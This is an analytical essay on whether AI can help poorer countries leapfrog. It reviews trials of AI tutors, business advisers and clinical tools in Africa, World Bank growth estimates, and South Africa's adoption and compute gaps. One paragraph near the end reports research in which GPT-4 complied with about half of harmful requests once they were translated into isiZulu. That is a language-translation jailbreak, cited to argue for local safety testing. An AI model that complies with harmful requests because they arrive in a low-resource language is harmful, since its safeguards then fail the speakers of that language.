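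A chief executive has an obvious motive to blame the market rather than the management, but the explanation holds up reasonably well elsewhere. *The Replication Limits of M-Pesa in Latin America*, a 2016 article from CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, argues that M-Pesa offered people two new things, a service close to home and very little paperwork. It had nothing to add where banks or shops already provided both. Brazil had almost 300,000 banking agents, and Mexico's Oxxo convenience stores handled around 85 million financial transactions a month in 2015. A phone company succeeded with a similar service in Paraguay, where, as a newcomer, it brought these conveniences to the market.

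The author also points out that the same parent company succeeded in Kenya and failed in South Africa. This is weaker evidence than the Latin American comparison, which covers several countries and many firms. Safaricom ran the Kenyan service and Vodacom the South African one, and sister companies can differ a lot in competence.

M-Pesa could fail in South Africa without any obstruction from the banks, because they already served most customers well enough. The failure of a leapfrogging technology can therefore be a sign that a country has less need of it, which is partly good news for South Africa. It is bad news for the South Africans who still had no account, because they were too few or too poor to keep the service going on their own. A middle-income country with a modern economy alongside deep poverty may often have this problem, since the people who would gain most from a new system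 cannot support it alone and everyone else is content with the old one.

### Technologies arrive sooner but people use them less

While the M-Pesa example covers one product in two countries, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It fits a curve to each technology's spread through each country. A curve that starts later means a longer adoption lag, and one that levels off lower means people there use the technology less intensively, even after allowing for the country's income.

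New technologies now reach countries much sooner after they are invented. Mechanical spindles for spinning cotton, which date from 1779, took an average of 130 years to reach a country, while the internet took 6. This lag fell faster outside the West than within it, so poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies. But the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened, since the shortfall outside the West tends to be larger for newer inventions than for older ones. Across all the technologies, the average country's intensity of use is 47% of the Western level.

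Comin and Mestieri then fed these patterns into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the simulation, the patterns of adoption and use account for about 75% of that widening, with much of the effect coming from the late arrival of technologies in the nineteenth century and from light use of them in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged.

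The study's figures for telephones show that even the best example of leapfrogging left a large gap in use. Landlines took 49 years to reach the average country, where intensity of use came to about a third of the Western level. Mobile phones did better, taking 14 years and reaching nearly half the Western level. The study probably misses much of the later mobile boom in Africa, since it follows incomes only to 2000.

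A technology can be available, and even profitable, without people using it much. Acemoglu and colleagues describe experiments in western Kenya in which farmers passed up fertiliser that had long been available and would apparently have paid for itself. They bought it when they were offered a small discount just after the harvest, when they had money.

Skipping a stage can also do harm if the stage was useful. The economist Dani Rodrik, in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), found that many developing countries now start to lose manufacturing at much lower incomes than the early industrialisers did. Latin America has been hit badly, while several Asian exporters have largely escaped. Factories gave earlier latecomers a way to move large numbers of people with little schooling out of farming and into more productive work. A country that goes straight from farms to services has, in a sense,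 leapfrogged, but it may have skipped the stage that made its predecessors rich. Missing out on those factory jobs is a more serious loss than Kenya's never having laid more landlines, and it is not obvious that a cheap new technology can replace them.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

In a China Daily interview, *AI can speed up development of Global South* (2026), two Chinese academics, Xu Xiujun and Jiang Tianjiao, argue that AI can help developing countries leapfrog. They say these countries can adapt existing models to local conditions and access them over the internet without buying costly hardware. Their argument is mainly about using AI, which is much easier than building it.

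A village without a doctor has no sunk investment in an older system to protect, and the alternative to a medical chatbot there is no advice at all. A private hospital in Johannesburg already has specialists and working routines, so it may see little need for AI, just as South African bank customers saw little need for M-Pesa. Sunk investment has the opposite effect among companies that build AI models. The leaders' past spending gives them a head start because it went into chips, data centres and researchers for AI itself.

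The cost of entry differs even more between using AI and building it. Someone who already owns a smartphone and can afford the data can try a chatbot for little or nothing, although somebody has to pay for the compute behind each answer. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the window that Perez and Soete describe has presumably been closing for them as models have grown. It remains open for firms that adapt open-weight models to local needs.

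Using a chatbot seems easy to learn, since people can ask for what they want in ordinary words, but judging the answer is harder. An M-Pesa customer knows within minutes whether the money has arrived, while a patient who gets wrong medical advice from a chatbot may not find out until it is too late. Xu and Jiang accept that AI demands more than basic digital literacy. Trials in real schools and clinics are needed to show how much this matters in practice. Building models requires scarce specialists, whom richer companies can hire away.

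Phones are often available, but many of the other complementary systems that AI needs are not. A chatbot can recommend a drug, but a patient still needs a pharmacy that stocks it. Xu and Jiang list weak power supplies and networks, too little computing power and a shortage of local data and talent among the obstacles. These gaps limit how intensively people can use AI even if it arrives almost at once, so the number of people who have tried a chatbot may be a poor measure of how much a country is gaining from AI.

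Data centres need most of these systems before they can open. They are much more like the big plants built by Gerschenkron's latecomers than like mobile phones, because they are large and expensive, rely on borrowed technology, and need a bank or a government willing to pay. Countries have caught up by building such plants, but that took years of heavy investment, as ordinary industrialisation does, and skipped very little.

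## Has AI improved work, schooling or health care in poorer countries?

AI tools have helped some people in poorer countries with particular tasks. Researchers have measured several of these gains in randomised trials, which assign the tool by chance so that the people with and without it should otherwise be similar. The results are most encouraging in schools and most mixed in small businesses. But the trials measured outcomes such as test scores, profits and clinical errors, not national economic growth.

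These trials also used far weaker models than those of late 2026. A newer tutor or adviser might well do better, so the trials are a poor guide to how good AI advice can be. They are more useful for understanding what people do with the advice, which has probably changed much less.

### Small businesses and farms

AI seems to be worth more to a business that also learns how to use it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a study by Kim and colleagues (2026) of more than 500 start-ups in middle- and high-income countries. Founders in an accelerator, a training programme for young companies, learned how other firms had used AI successfully. These lessons raised AI adoption by 44% and almost doubled revenues. But founders who join an accelerator are unusually ambitious, and most businesses in poor countries are very different from start-ups.

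Otis and colleagues tested AI advice on much more ordinary businesses in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose work included selling food, farming and washing cars. From May to November 2023, a randomly chosen half could ask an AI adviser for help over WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Eighty percent of the owners had never used generative AI before, according to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

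The researchers could not detect any average effect on revenues or profits, but gains for some owners seem to have roughly cancelled out losses for others. Owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The effect on the weak performers was more than 0.20 standard deviations below the effect on the strong ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread within a group.) The researchers are more confident about this gap than about the gain for strong performers, which is why they write "may have".

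Stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. The World Bank adds that weaker owners were more likely to act on generic suggestions that did not suit their business. It also says stronger owners got more tailored advice from the chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with the published finding that the advice did not differ. The Bank describes the adviser as "successful in improving business performance", except for less profitable firms, which is too generous because the trial found no detectable average effect.

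The trial is evidence against the idea that AI can make up for a shortage of business skills. Owners could easily get good advice, but they still needed judgement to recognise it, and those with the least judgement lost money. A newer model might collect more details about the business before giving advice, which could help, but the owner would still have to decide what to do. Because the trial followed individual owners, it also cannot show whether those who gained took customers from their neighbours, a concern previously raised about M-Pesa.

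Farmers may benefit from AI more easily, since a forecast requires less interpretation than business advice. In Telangana, India, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others made net savings of as much as $560. Those figures are maximums, so a typical farmer presumably gained less. According to the World Bank, a programme in Ethiopia that replaced standard fertiliser recommendations with advice for each plot reached more than 50,000 smallholders and raised wheat yields by 38%.

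The largest reported gains in farming are the least reliable. Users of Virtual Agronomist, an advisory service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not use it. The Bank itself warns that farmers who choose to sign up may be better managers or have easier access to fertiliser. Suri and Jack's study of M-Pesa accounted for this kind of self-selection, but a simple comparison of users with their neighbours does not.

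### Tutors in Nigeria and Ghana

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested an AI tutor in public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria. They randomly chose first-year senior secondary students for a six-week after-school English programme, where the students practised with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. According to ICTworks, teachers gave the students a prompt to start each session, helped while they worked and ended with a short discussion of what they had learned.

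Students in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. In English alone, the gain was 0.23 standard deviations, enough in a typical spread of marks to move a student from the middle of the class past about nine of every hundred classmates. The English figure is the better one to use because English was the main outcome and students outside the programme had much less opportunity to learn about AI.

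BusinessDay reported gains equivalent to 1.5 to 2 years of regular schooling. If that conversion starts from the overall gain of 0.31, it implies that an ordinary year of school adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. Much of the reported figure's size therefore reflects how little students learn in a normal year, and it does not mean that they covered two years of the curriculum in six weeks.

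The trial measured the effect of the whole programme, which included extra hours of English, a teacher and a computer as well as the chatbot. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need a comparison group that attended the same sessions with the same teachers but without AI. Six weeks is also too short to tell whether students keep what they have learned. World Bank staff both ran the programme and evaluated it, which is a reason for somebody else to repeat the trial. The Bank's analytics team confirmed that the data and code reproduce the published results, according to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). That rules out some mistakes, but another school could still get a different result.

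A longer programme in Ghana used simpler equipment. Pupils learned mathematics by exchanging text messages with a chatbot tutor called Rori on basic phones, in two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. Henkel and colleagues published a randomised trial of Rori in 2024, and the World Bank puts the gain at nearly a full year of learning for about $5 a pupil. A chatbot's novelty can wear off in eight months, so it is a less plausible explanation for this result than for the Nigerian one.

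Pupils would probably also benefit from an extra hour of maths practice every week with a decent textbook, and people wrote the scripted lessons Rori relies on, so the AI may deserve only part of the credit. The $5 is the running cost and seems to leave out the cost of developing the lessons or supervising the pupils. Still, even several times that amount would be cheap for a year of mathematics, and Rori is probably the strongest example here of useful AI that a poor country could afford.

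Students used both tutors on a fixed timetable. Left to themselves, students may use a chatbot to avoid learning. The Bank cites research in which students with unrestricted access to AI did worse on later tests, apparently because they had skipped the difficult work that helps people retain what they learn. A government that hands out chatbot subscriptions should therefore not expect the results seen in Nigeria.

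AI may also reach pupils through their teachers. In Sierra Leone, teachers with an AI assistant on WhatsApp used it more than ordinary web search because it was cheaper and better at matching lessons to their pupils' level. This shows that teachers found it useful, but it would take test results to show that pupils learned more.

In South Africa, Bowles and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of teaching, aimed at adults. They sent people AI-assisted fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. The recipients became better at recognising new misinformation, including claims that the fact-checks had presumably not covered. This would be cheap to repeat because so many South Africans already use WhatsApp, but recognising a false claim in a survey is easier than rejecting one sent by a relative.

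### An AI safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise with a network of clinics in Nairobi, produced some of the most useful evidence on health care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its test of AI Consult, a tool it developed with help from OpenAI. The tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, but the clinician makes every decision. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

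The researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed a random sample of about 5,700 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so most of the errors remained. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a study needs many more patients to detect a difference in health than a difference in errors.

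The reviewers judged the visits from written records, so the tool may have improved the notes somewhat more than the care. OpenAI's staff also helped write the study and had an interest in the result. But a drop in errors across thousands of real visits is much better evidence than a high score on a medical exam, which companies usually use to show that a model knows medicine.

Penda was an unusually good place to try this because it had invested heavily in digital records and already employed more than 100 licensed clinical officers. In 2019 and 2020 it had used a system without AI that reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve quality, that system had a large effect, although it could not handle the variety of cases that clinicians saw. A clinic that still keeps paper records might gain more from simple electronic reminders than from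 a language model, and it would need electronic records first for either.

Other medical tools have produced narrower results. In Bangladesh, AI that reads images of the eye raised the number of people screened each day for diabetic eye disease by nearly 40%, though screening saves sight only if the people who need treatment then get it. In a randomised trial at 40 health facilities, Kenyan mothers who used PROMPTS, a service that answers their questions by text message, gained knowledge and sought care more often. The service now answers in Swahili using an open-weight model that its makers adapted from one by Meta.

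Tools can also fail outside the places where they were trained. One eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Patients there may have to pay for each test, so recommendations that seem cautious can harm them.

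There is little evidence on whether AI has improved health care in poorer countries, even though many people are working on medical AI. In research for the World Bank, Sautmann and Weinert reviewed 9,762 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 had tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a poor setting, and just 17 could show that the tool caused a change in health, quality of care or efficiency. A health minister considering such a tool will therefore usually have to buy it without good evidence that it works or pay for a trial.

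### Why the World Bank expects AI to speed up development

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, makes the most detailed case for AI in developing countries. It argues that countries with few experts should gain a lot from AI, which can do part of an expert's work or help a nurse or a young teacher do it. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7, and training enough of them would take generations.

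The Bank also thinks countries can have this without building frontier models. It recommends that they "adopt" existing tools, then "adapt" them to local languages and conditions, and it leaves "advancing" the technology to the few that can afford to. The price of output from a model about as good as the first ChatGPT fell from around $20 per million tokens (small pieces of text) in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later. The Bank is particularly keen on "small AI", meaning cheap tools for narrow tasks that can work offline or over a basic phone.

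The Bank says that to benefit from AI, countries need reliable electricity, internet connections and people who can read, which many of them lack. They also need data in local languages and officials who can tell a good product from a bad one. It thinks the benefits will depend much more on how widely and well people use AI than on how capable AI becomes.

The World Bank's press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) promises a century's development within a decade. The foreword to the full report uses a similar phrase more narrowly, to describe extending medical, legal, educational and farming services to billions of people who lack them. The phrase makes some sense there, since training enough doctors and teachers might take a century. It is not a forecast that economies will grow ten times as fast, and the Bank's growth estimates are far lower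 than that.

### How the Bank estimates the growth

The Bank's estimates rest on a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu applied to AI in 2024. It multiplies two numbers. In simplified form,

gain in productivity = s × c,

where s is the share of the economy's output that comes from tasks AI can help with, and c is the average saving on those tasks. Suppose that people use AI for tasks worth 5% of GDP and that it makes those tasks 20% cheaper. The economy then becomes 1% more productive. If people in a poorer country use AI for only a third as much of their work, the gain there is about 0.3%.

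Acemoglu estimated a total gain of just 0.66% over ten years for the United States. Other economists used similar methods with more optimistic assumptions and got much larger gains. The World Bank extended the approach to 52 countries, adjusting for how much of each country's work suits AI and how many people there use it. It estimated that rich countries would gain more than twice as much as developing ones. Under Acemoglu's approach, about two-thirds of the difference comes from lower use of AI in developing countries, and the rest comes from their having fewer jobs that suit it.

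The Bank then used these gains to estimate potential growth, the rate that an economy can sustain. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises average growth in developing countries from 4.1% a year to 4.9%. Over ten years, the extra 0.8 points would make an economy about 8% larger than it would otherwise have been. A country would get about twelve years of growth in ten, which would be very welcome but far less than a century's worth.

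This also resolves most of the conflict between the Bank's "century" claim and the International Monetary Fund's forecast that AI will add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, because the Bank's claim is a slogan about services, not a forecast of output. The two institutions' output figures are fairly close, though the Bank's is an upper estimate for a much wider group of countries.

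In the same scenario, developing countries still catch up with rich ones, but less than half as fast as they would without AI. AI raises growth in rich countries from 1.2% to 3.6%, three times the increase in developing countries. Developing economies then grow only 1.3 percentage points faster than rich ones, compared with 2.9 points without AI. The Bank warns that AI is likely to increase inequality between countries unless poorer ones adopt it much faster than they have so far.

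The Bank urges caution about its estimates, which could be too low or too high. They assume that today's rates of use continue and that all industries adopt AI at the same rate, although technology and professional firms are well ahead. The Bank also lists task-level studies with productivity gains of 6% to 88% and describes them as measuring cause and effect, but the 88% comes from a survey that asked software engineers how productive they felt.

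The method's most serious omission leads it to understate AI's benefits. It counts savings on work that people already do, but gives AI little or no credit for advice to a mother who would otherwise have had none, or for a child who learns more mathematics and earns more twenty years later. Yet the Bank bases its case on this kind of benefit, which is also the kind that the Ghanaian and Kenyan trials measured. The Bank acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the full effect of better schooling and health care on incomes, so its growth figures neither support nor refute its best argument.

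### From a trial to a whole country

A few AI tools have reached large numbers of people. More than three million have enrolled in PROMPTS, and Kenya's courts use an algorithm to assign over 10,000 cases a year to more than 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a backlog. But enrolment figures measure only reach, and the PROMPTS trial measured results at 40 facilities. Researchers would have to test the service again at a much larger scale to know what it does for three million people. The World Bank says definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth, creating better jobs or improving services at scale is "hard to find".

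Programmes often become less effective as they grow. The Nigerian tutoring scheme needed teachers who could guide students through each session, and a ministry that extended it to every school would have to find thousands more of them. Penda's clinicians already had years of practice with digital tools. Trials usually take place where somebody is keen to run them, so their results tend to be better than an average site would achieve.

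Early signs of AI's effect across large groups of companies come mostly from richer places. AI raised labour productivity by an average of 4% among 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. In China, the gains went mainly to large firms, already productive firms and provinces with strong digital infrastructure. This looks much like the Kenyan trial on a larger scale, with stronger businesses pulling further ahead.

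In the Bank's own survey, about a fifth of small firms in six developing countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, used AI chatbots, not far behind small American firms. But the survey left out unregistered businesses and those with fewer than five workers. In the poorer developing countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. So the survey missed many of the people the Bank most hopes to help.

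AI reached the public in poorer countries early but is not widely used there, a pattern Comin and Mestieri found for other recent technologies. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half its traffic. Yet by April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in rich countries had adopted it, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in the poorest. These figures count only people who are online, so the gap among all adults is wider.

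None of the trials shows a country skipping a stage of development. The Nigerian students still went to school, with a teacher in the room, and Penda's patients still saw a clinician. A better weather forecast raises a farmer's income but doesn't move anyone out of farming. PROMPTS comes closest to leapfrogging because a mother can get an answer without a nurse, but it works partly by sending her to a clinic, so it still needs clinics. AI has so far mostly made existing schools, clinics and farms work better, and it helps least where they are missing.

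That may still be worth a great deal, and it affects how much a poor country would lose if AI companies slowed down. A tutor that already works on a basic phone does not need a more advanced model, and most of its potential pupils have yet to use the current ones. In the foreword, however, Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, advises developing countries to let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity" and get on with using it. But if the benefits depend mainly on spreading existing tools, as his own report argues, a developing country can support caution about building more advanced AI without giving up many of those benefits.

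## What do South Africa and other African countries lack?

If poorer countries stand to gain mostly from AI tools that already exist, a large part of their problem is access, meaning the ability to use AI at all. People need electricity, a phone and a data connection, and enough money to pay for them. Ramaphosa also asked the BRICS leaders for capacity, the ability to run, adapt and check AI at home. A country can have one without the other. Every student in Cape Town could be using ChatGPT while South Africa owned no computer able to run anything like it, and cheaper mobile data would not give the country one. A government could also build a supercomputer in the capital while half the country's villages had no power, and farmers in those villages would still lack the electricity they need to use AI.

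### Who uses AI

South Africans use AI more than most people in developing countries do. Microsoft estimates that 23.1% of South Africans aged 15 to 64 used it in the first quarter of 2026, up from 21.1% in the second half of 2025, which put the country 46th of 147 economies, IT-Online reported. The table compares these estimates with the averages in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and TechCentral's figures for other African countries.

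| Country or group | Working-age people using generative AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | 31.3% |
| Global North | 27.5% |
| South Africa | 23.1% |
| World | 17.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% |
| Egypt | 14.8% |
| Nigeria | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 8.7% |
| Ethiopia | under 8% |

Microsoft works from data that its own products send back, adjusting for factors such as internet penetration and its share of each market. Other methods give very different results. Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* notes that Kenya leads the world with 97.5% in a survey by the market-research company GWI, which also counts AI features inside programs such as Canva. Microsoft counts only standalone tools like ChatGPT. It probably also misses people who reach AI by text message from a basic phone, as many Kenyan mothers do through PROMPTS, so 8.7% may be too low.

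Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries as widening. Its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) reports that 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South used AI in the first half of 2025. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese account of Microsoft's next update, gives 28.8% and 16.2% for the second quarter of 2026. The gap therefore grew from 9.8 points to 12.6, but the ratio of the North's rate to the South's barely changed, from about 1.75 to 1.78. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, says the gap seemed to be shrinking for ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025. On these figures, poor countries are far behind and are not catching up quickly.

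Many people who don't use AI are offline. Microsoft puts internet access at 65.7% in the Global South and 90.1% in the North. Dividing AI use by internet access suggests that about 23% of people online in the South use AI, compared with 31% in the North. If the South had the North's internet access, and newcomers took up AI as readily as the South's current internet users, nearly half of the gap in AI use would close. Newcomers would probably take it up more slowly, since people who are still offline tend to be poorer and to have had less schooling. The calculation is also somewhat circular because Microsoft uses internet penetration to estimate AI use.

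Using AI depends first on having electricity. Roughly nine in ten South Africans have it, but only about three-quarters of Kenyans and six in ten Nigerians do. Vijay Prashad, who directs the Tricontinental Institute for Social Research, told a conference in Beijing in October that some Kenyans cannot even charge a phone, let alone use AI (中国新闻网's *学者谈人工智能普惠发展* (2026)). These shortages leave the very poorest countries with almost no AI use. Those countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT usage, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

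High prices also keep people from using AI, even where they have phone signal. An AI service can reach a phone without internet by text message, but phone companies charge high prices to deliver automated texts. The Center for Global Development looked at the rates that some governments set for passing texts between networks, which average $0.06 per hundred messages. If delivery costs no more than that, the typical operator may be charging over 90 times its cost, or around five cents a text. An AI service that sent a farmer 30 texts a month would spend about $1.60 on delivery alone, though a regulator could lower that price.

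### What a subscription costs

ChatGPT Plus, a standard paid subscription, costs $20 a month almost anywhere. To see how heavy that is, divide it by average monthly income:

share of income = 20 ÷ (annual income per person ÷ 12).

National income per person is roughly $6,000 a year in South Africa, $600 in Malawi and $84,000 in the United States. A year of the subscription therefore costs about 4% of that income in South Africa, 40% in Malawi and 0.3% in the United States.

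*Artificial Intelligence for the few* compares such prices with a UN guideline that digital services like broadband should cost no more than 2% of national income per head. By that standard, ChatGPT Plus is affordable only where the average income is at least $12,000 a year, twice South Africa's. Even this test is lenient, because the guideline was meant for the internet connection, which a household has to pay for before it can use the chatbot.

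Averages hide wide inequality in South Africa, where about a third of the workforce is unemployed and a small minority earns much of the income. An engineer in Sandton can afford $20 far more easily than a domestic worker in Soweto. Most people do not need the paid version, though, because chatbots have free tiers. OpenAI has also introduced a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 in the United States, but even at that price a Malawian on an average income would pay 16% of it. Free tiers limit how much people can use the better models, so cost is a much smaller barrier to trying AI than to relying on it.

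### Compute, power and people

AI capacity depends first on computing power, and South Africa's public researchers have very little of it. Their national supercomputer, Lengau in Cape Town, dates from 2016 and can do about a million billion calculations a second. Finland's LUMI can do roughly 380 times as many. The CSIR, the state research council that hosts Lengau, has warned of a national gap in AI computing, according to *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap* (van Rooyen, 2026).

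How much this matters depends on whether the country wants to run models or train them, because running a model takes far less compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which fill about 670 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips hold about 1,100 gigabytes, so a single server costing several hundred thousand dollars can run the model for a modest number of people at once. A health ministry could afford that. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips for about two months, and today's frontier models take far more. South Africa could not train a competitor to them, and nobody in its government has seriously proposed it.

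Electricity is a smaller obstacle to a modest amount of AI computing than South Africa's history of blackouts might suggest. Three thousand AI chips at 700 watts each draw about 2 megawatts, or perhaps 4 with cooling and other equipment, and the country's peak demand is a little over 30,000 megawatts. But a one-gigawatt campus of the kind American companies are building would take about 3% of that peak. Reliability is the more immediate worry. Eskom, the state power company, cut supply on most days of 2023. The cuts have since become much rarer, but anyone building a data centre will still want backup power.

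Skilled people may be scarcer than electricity. Advertised demand for AI skills in South Africa has risen 352% since 2019, according to World Bank research described in ITWeb's *Microsoft, WCape to prepare residents for AI economy* (2026). Almost a quarter of the vacancies are in the Western Cape, which has about an eighth of the population. These figures don't measure how many posts stay empty. South Africa has more than 500,000 software developers by IT-Online's count, which is a decent pool to train from, though probably few have ever adapted or tested a large model.

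The Western Cape is responding with a training scheme, run with Microsoft, for people aged 18 to 35. It will use 83 public computer centres and 375 library sites to teach digital literacy, AI and Microsoft's Copilot. This should widen access, and the province's premier, Alan Winde, makes a good argument for it when he says an AI economy cannot be open only to people with the best devices and connections. The scheme will make quite a few people familiar with Microsoft's products, but it will not produce many who can look inside a model and judge whether it is safe.

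### Why AI costs more and works less well in isiZulu

About a quarter of South Africans speak isiZulu at home, and fewer than a tenth speak English. A model that works well only in English therefore works well for a minority, even if it is free. Models cost more to use in isiZulu and give worse answers, both because there is a shortage of written text in the language.

1. Before training a model, its developers build a vocabulary of tokens, or pieces of text. The software begins with single characters, finds the pair that occurs together most often, joins it into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times.
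2. English fills much of the text, so common English words end up as single tokens. IsiZulu words are rare in it and remain in fragments.
3. "Take one tablet twice a day" is six words and about six tokens. The isiZulu version, "Thatha iphilisi elilodwa kabili ngosuku", has only five words but might come to fifteen tokens.
4. Companies charge for each token. At fifteen tokens to six, a clinic's messaging service that would cost $1,000 a month in English would cost $2,500 in isiZulu for the same advice. The replies also take longer, and a long conversation fills the model's working memory sooner.
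5. During training, the model learns a language by predicting the next token again and again. With few isiZulu sentences to practise on, it sees each word in fewer contexts and makes more mistakes. It has to carry over much of what it knows about medicine or law from English.
6. Developers then hire people to rate the model's answers. They have fewer raters and fewer tests in small languages, so they are less likely to notice the mistakes.

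The ratio of tokens in that example is only illustrative, and the gap between languages is smaller in newer vocabularies than in older ones. But developers' own tests show the effect on quality. OpenAI's o1, a leading model of late 2024, answered about 92% of questions correctly on a broad exam in English and about 75% on the same exam in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language. The multilingual exam that Microsoft uses to track progress covers 14 languages besides English, but the only African ones are Arabic, Swahili and Yoruba, and none of the 14 is an official language of South Africa.

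Microsoft's example of Japanese suggests that a gap like this can close. On an older version of the exam, GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while the later GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. On a harder exam, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Microsoft links this progress to a rapid rise in AI use in Japan. It also says that use in South Korea grew by about five percentage points in the half-year when GPT-5, which is much better at Korean, came out. But GPT-5 was better at many other things too, so its improved Korean may not explain the growth. Japanese also has an enormous written record and a rich market that companies want to serve. isiZulu has neither, so models may get better at it as they improve in general, but no company has a strong reason to give it special attention.

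A model that is weak in a language can also be less safe in it. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into isiZulu, and GPT-4 complied with about half of them, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in English. Developers have had three years to fix this, but South Africans would have to test current models in their own languages to know whether the problem remains. This is probably the best practical argument for some local capacity. OpenAI has little to gain from hiring an isiZulu expert, while South Africa could employ one for far less than the cost of a data centre.

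### Ways to get sovereign capacity

Renting from a foreign cloud company is the quickest way to get compute. Microsoft and Amazon already have data centres in South Africa, and in March 2025 Microsoft promised to spend a further R5.4 billion there by the end of 2027. A ministry can rent chips by the hour and keep its data within the country, but it still depends on an American company that has to obey American law and can raise its prices. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah et al., 2026) lists mismatched payment systems and volatile exchange rates among the barriers that keep Africans from using the cloud. If providers charge in dollars and the rand loses 10% of its value, the same machine costs 11% more in rand.

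African companies can build the data centres instead. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in 2025 that it would open an "AI factory" in South Africa and planned to start with about 3,000 Nvidia chips. By count alone, that is more than DeepSeek used to train its 2024 model. A foreign government would find it harder to switch off African-owned machines in Africa. But Nvidia is American, and the US government decides which countries may buy its best chips. The chips also become outdated quickly, so Cassava will need to replace them within a few years. And because Cassava is a private company, the South African state would be a customer, with only the control over the machines that its contract gave it.

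A third possibility is to share a supercomputer in another country. Finland has offered to help South African researchers get time on LUMI, but the two countries had no deal by 1 November, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer*. LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, gives an idea of what a firmer arrangement costs. EuroHPC JU (2026), the European body that buys such machines, announced in August that Finland is building it with Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland. The contract is worth €387.8 million, and the machine should have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*. Norway is paying 220 million kroner, about €20 million, for just over 3% of LUMI-AI. That share will give it more compute than its own most powerful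 supercomputer, installed only in 2025, according to Digi.no's *Norge betaler 220 millioner for tre prosent av finsk superdatamaskin*.

That is a bargain, and it would be one for South Africa too if the Europeans agreed to sell. But South Africa would be buying research time. Scientists usually submit jobs to a supercomputer and wait their turn, which suits a linguist training a model on isiZulu but not a clinic that needs an answer while the patient is in the room. Norway also keeps its own machine as a fallback. South Africa would have an older and much weaker one, and no vote if its European partners decided to give their own researchers priority. Sharing compute among African countries could avoid some of these problems, but Manouan and colleagues find that strict data-sovereignty laws break up collaboration in the region. These laws can leave governments with too little compute to use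 the data they control.

Open-weight models supply the model but leave the country to find the machines to run it. The best of them are Chinese and run some months behind the leading American models, which is close enough for most clinics and schools. A ministry can keep the copy it downloads and train it further on local languages. But it cannot see what went into the original training, and a Chinese model may avoid subjects that Beijing finds sensitive. The ministry also depends on Chinese companies to keep publishing new versions for free, whatever Xi has offered BRICS. Microsoft estimated in its report on late 2025 that Africans already used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Most of them presumably use the company's app, though, which runs on DeepSeek's machines and gives their countries no capacity.

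These approaches combine well. A South African team could adapt a Chinese open-weight model on LUMI, run it on Cassava's chips and rent cloud computing when those chips fail. It would depend on China for the model, Finland for research computing time and the United States for the chips, but none of the three could easily shut it down alone. For a country of South Africa's size, AI sovereignty probably amounts to this, which is much more than most countries have.

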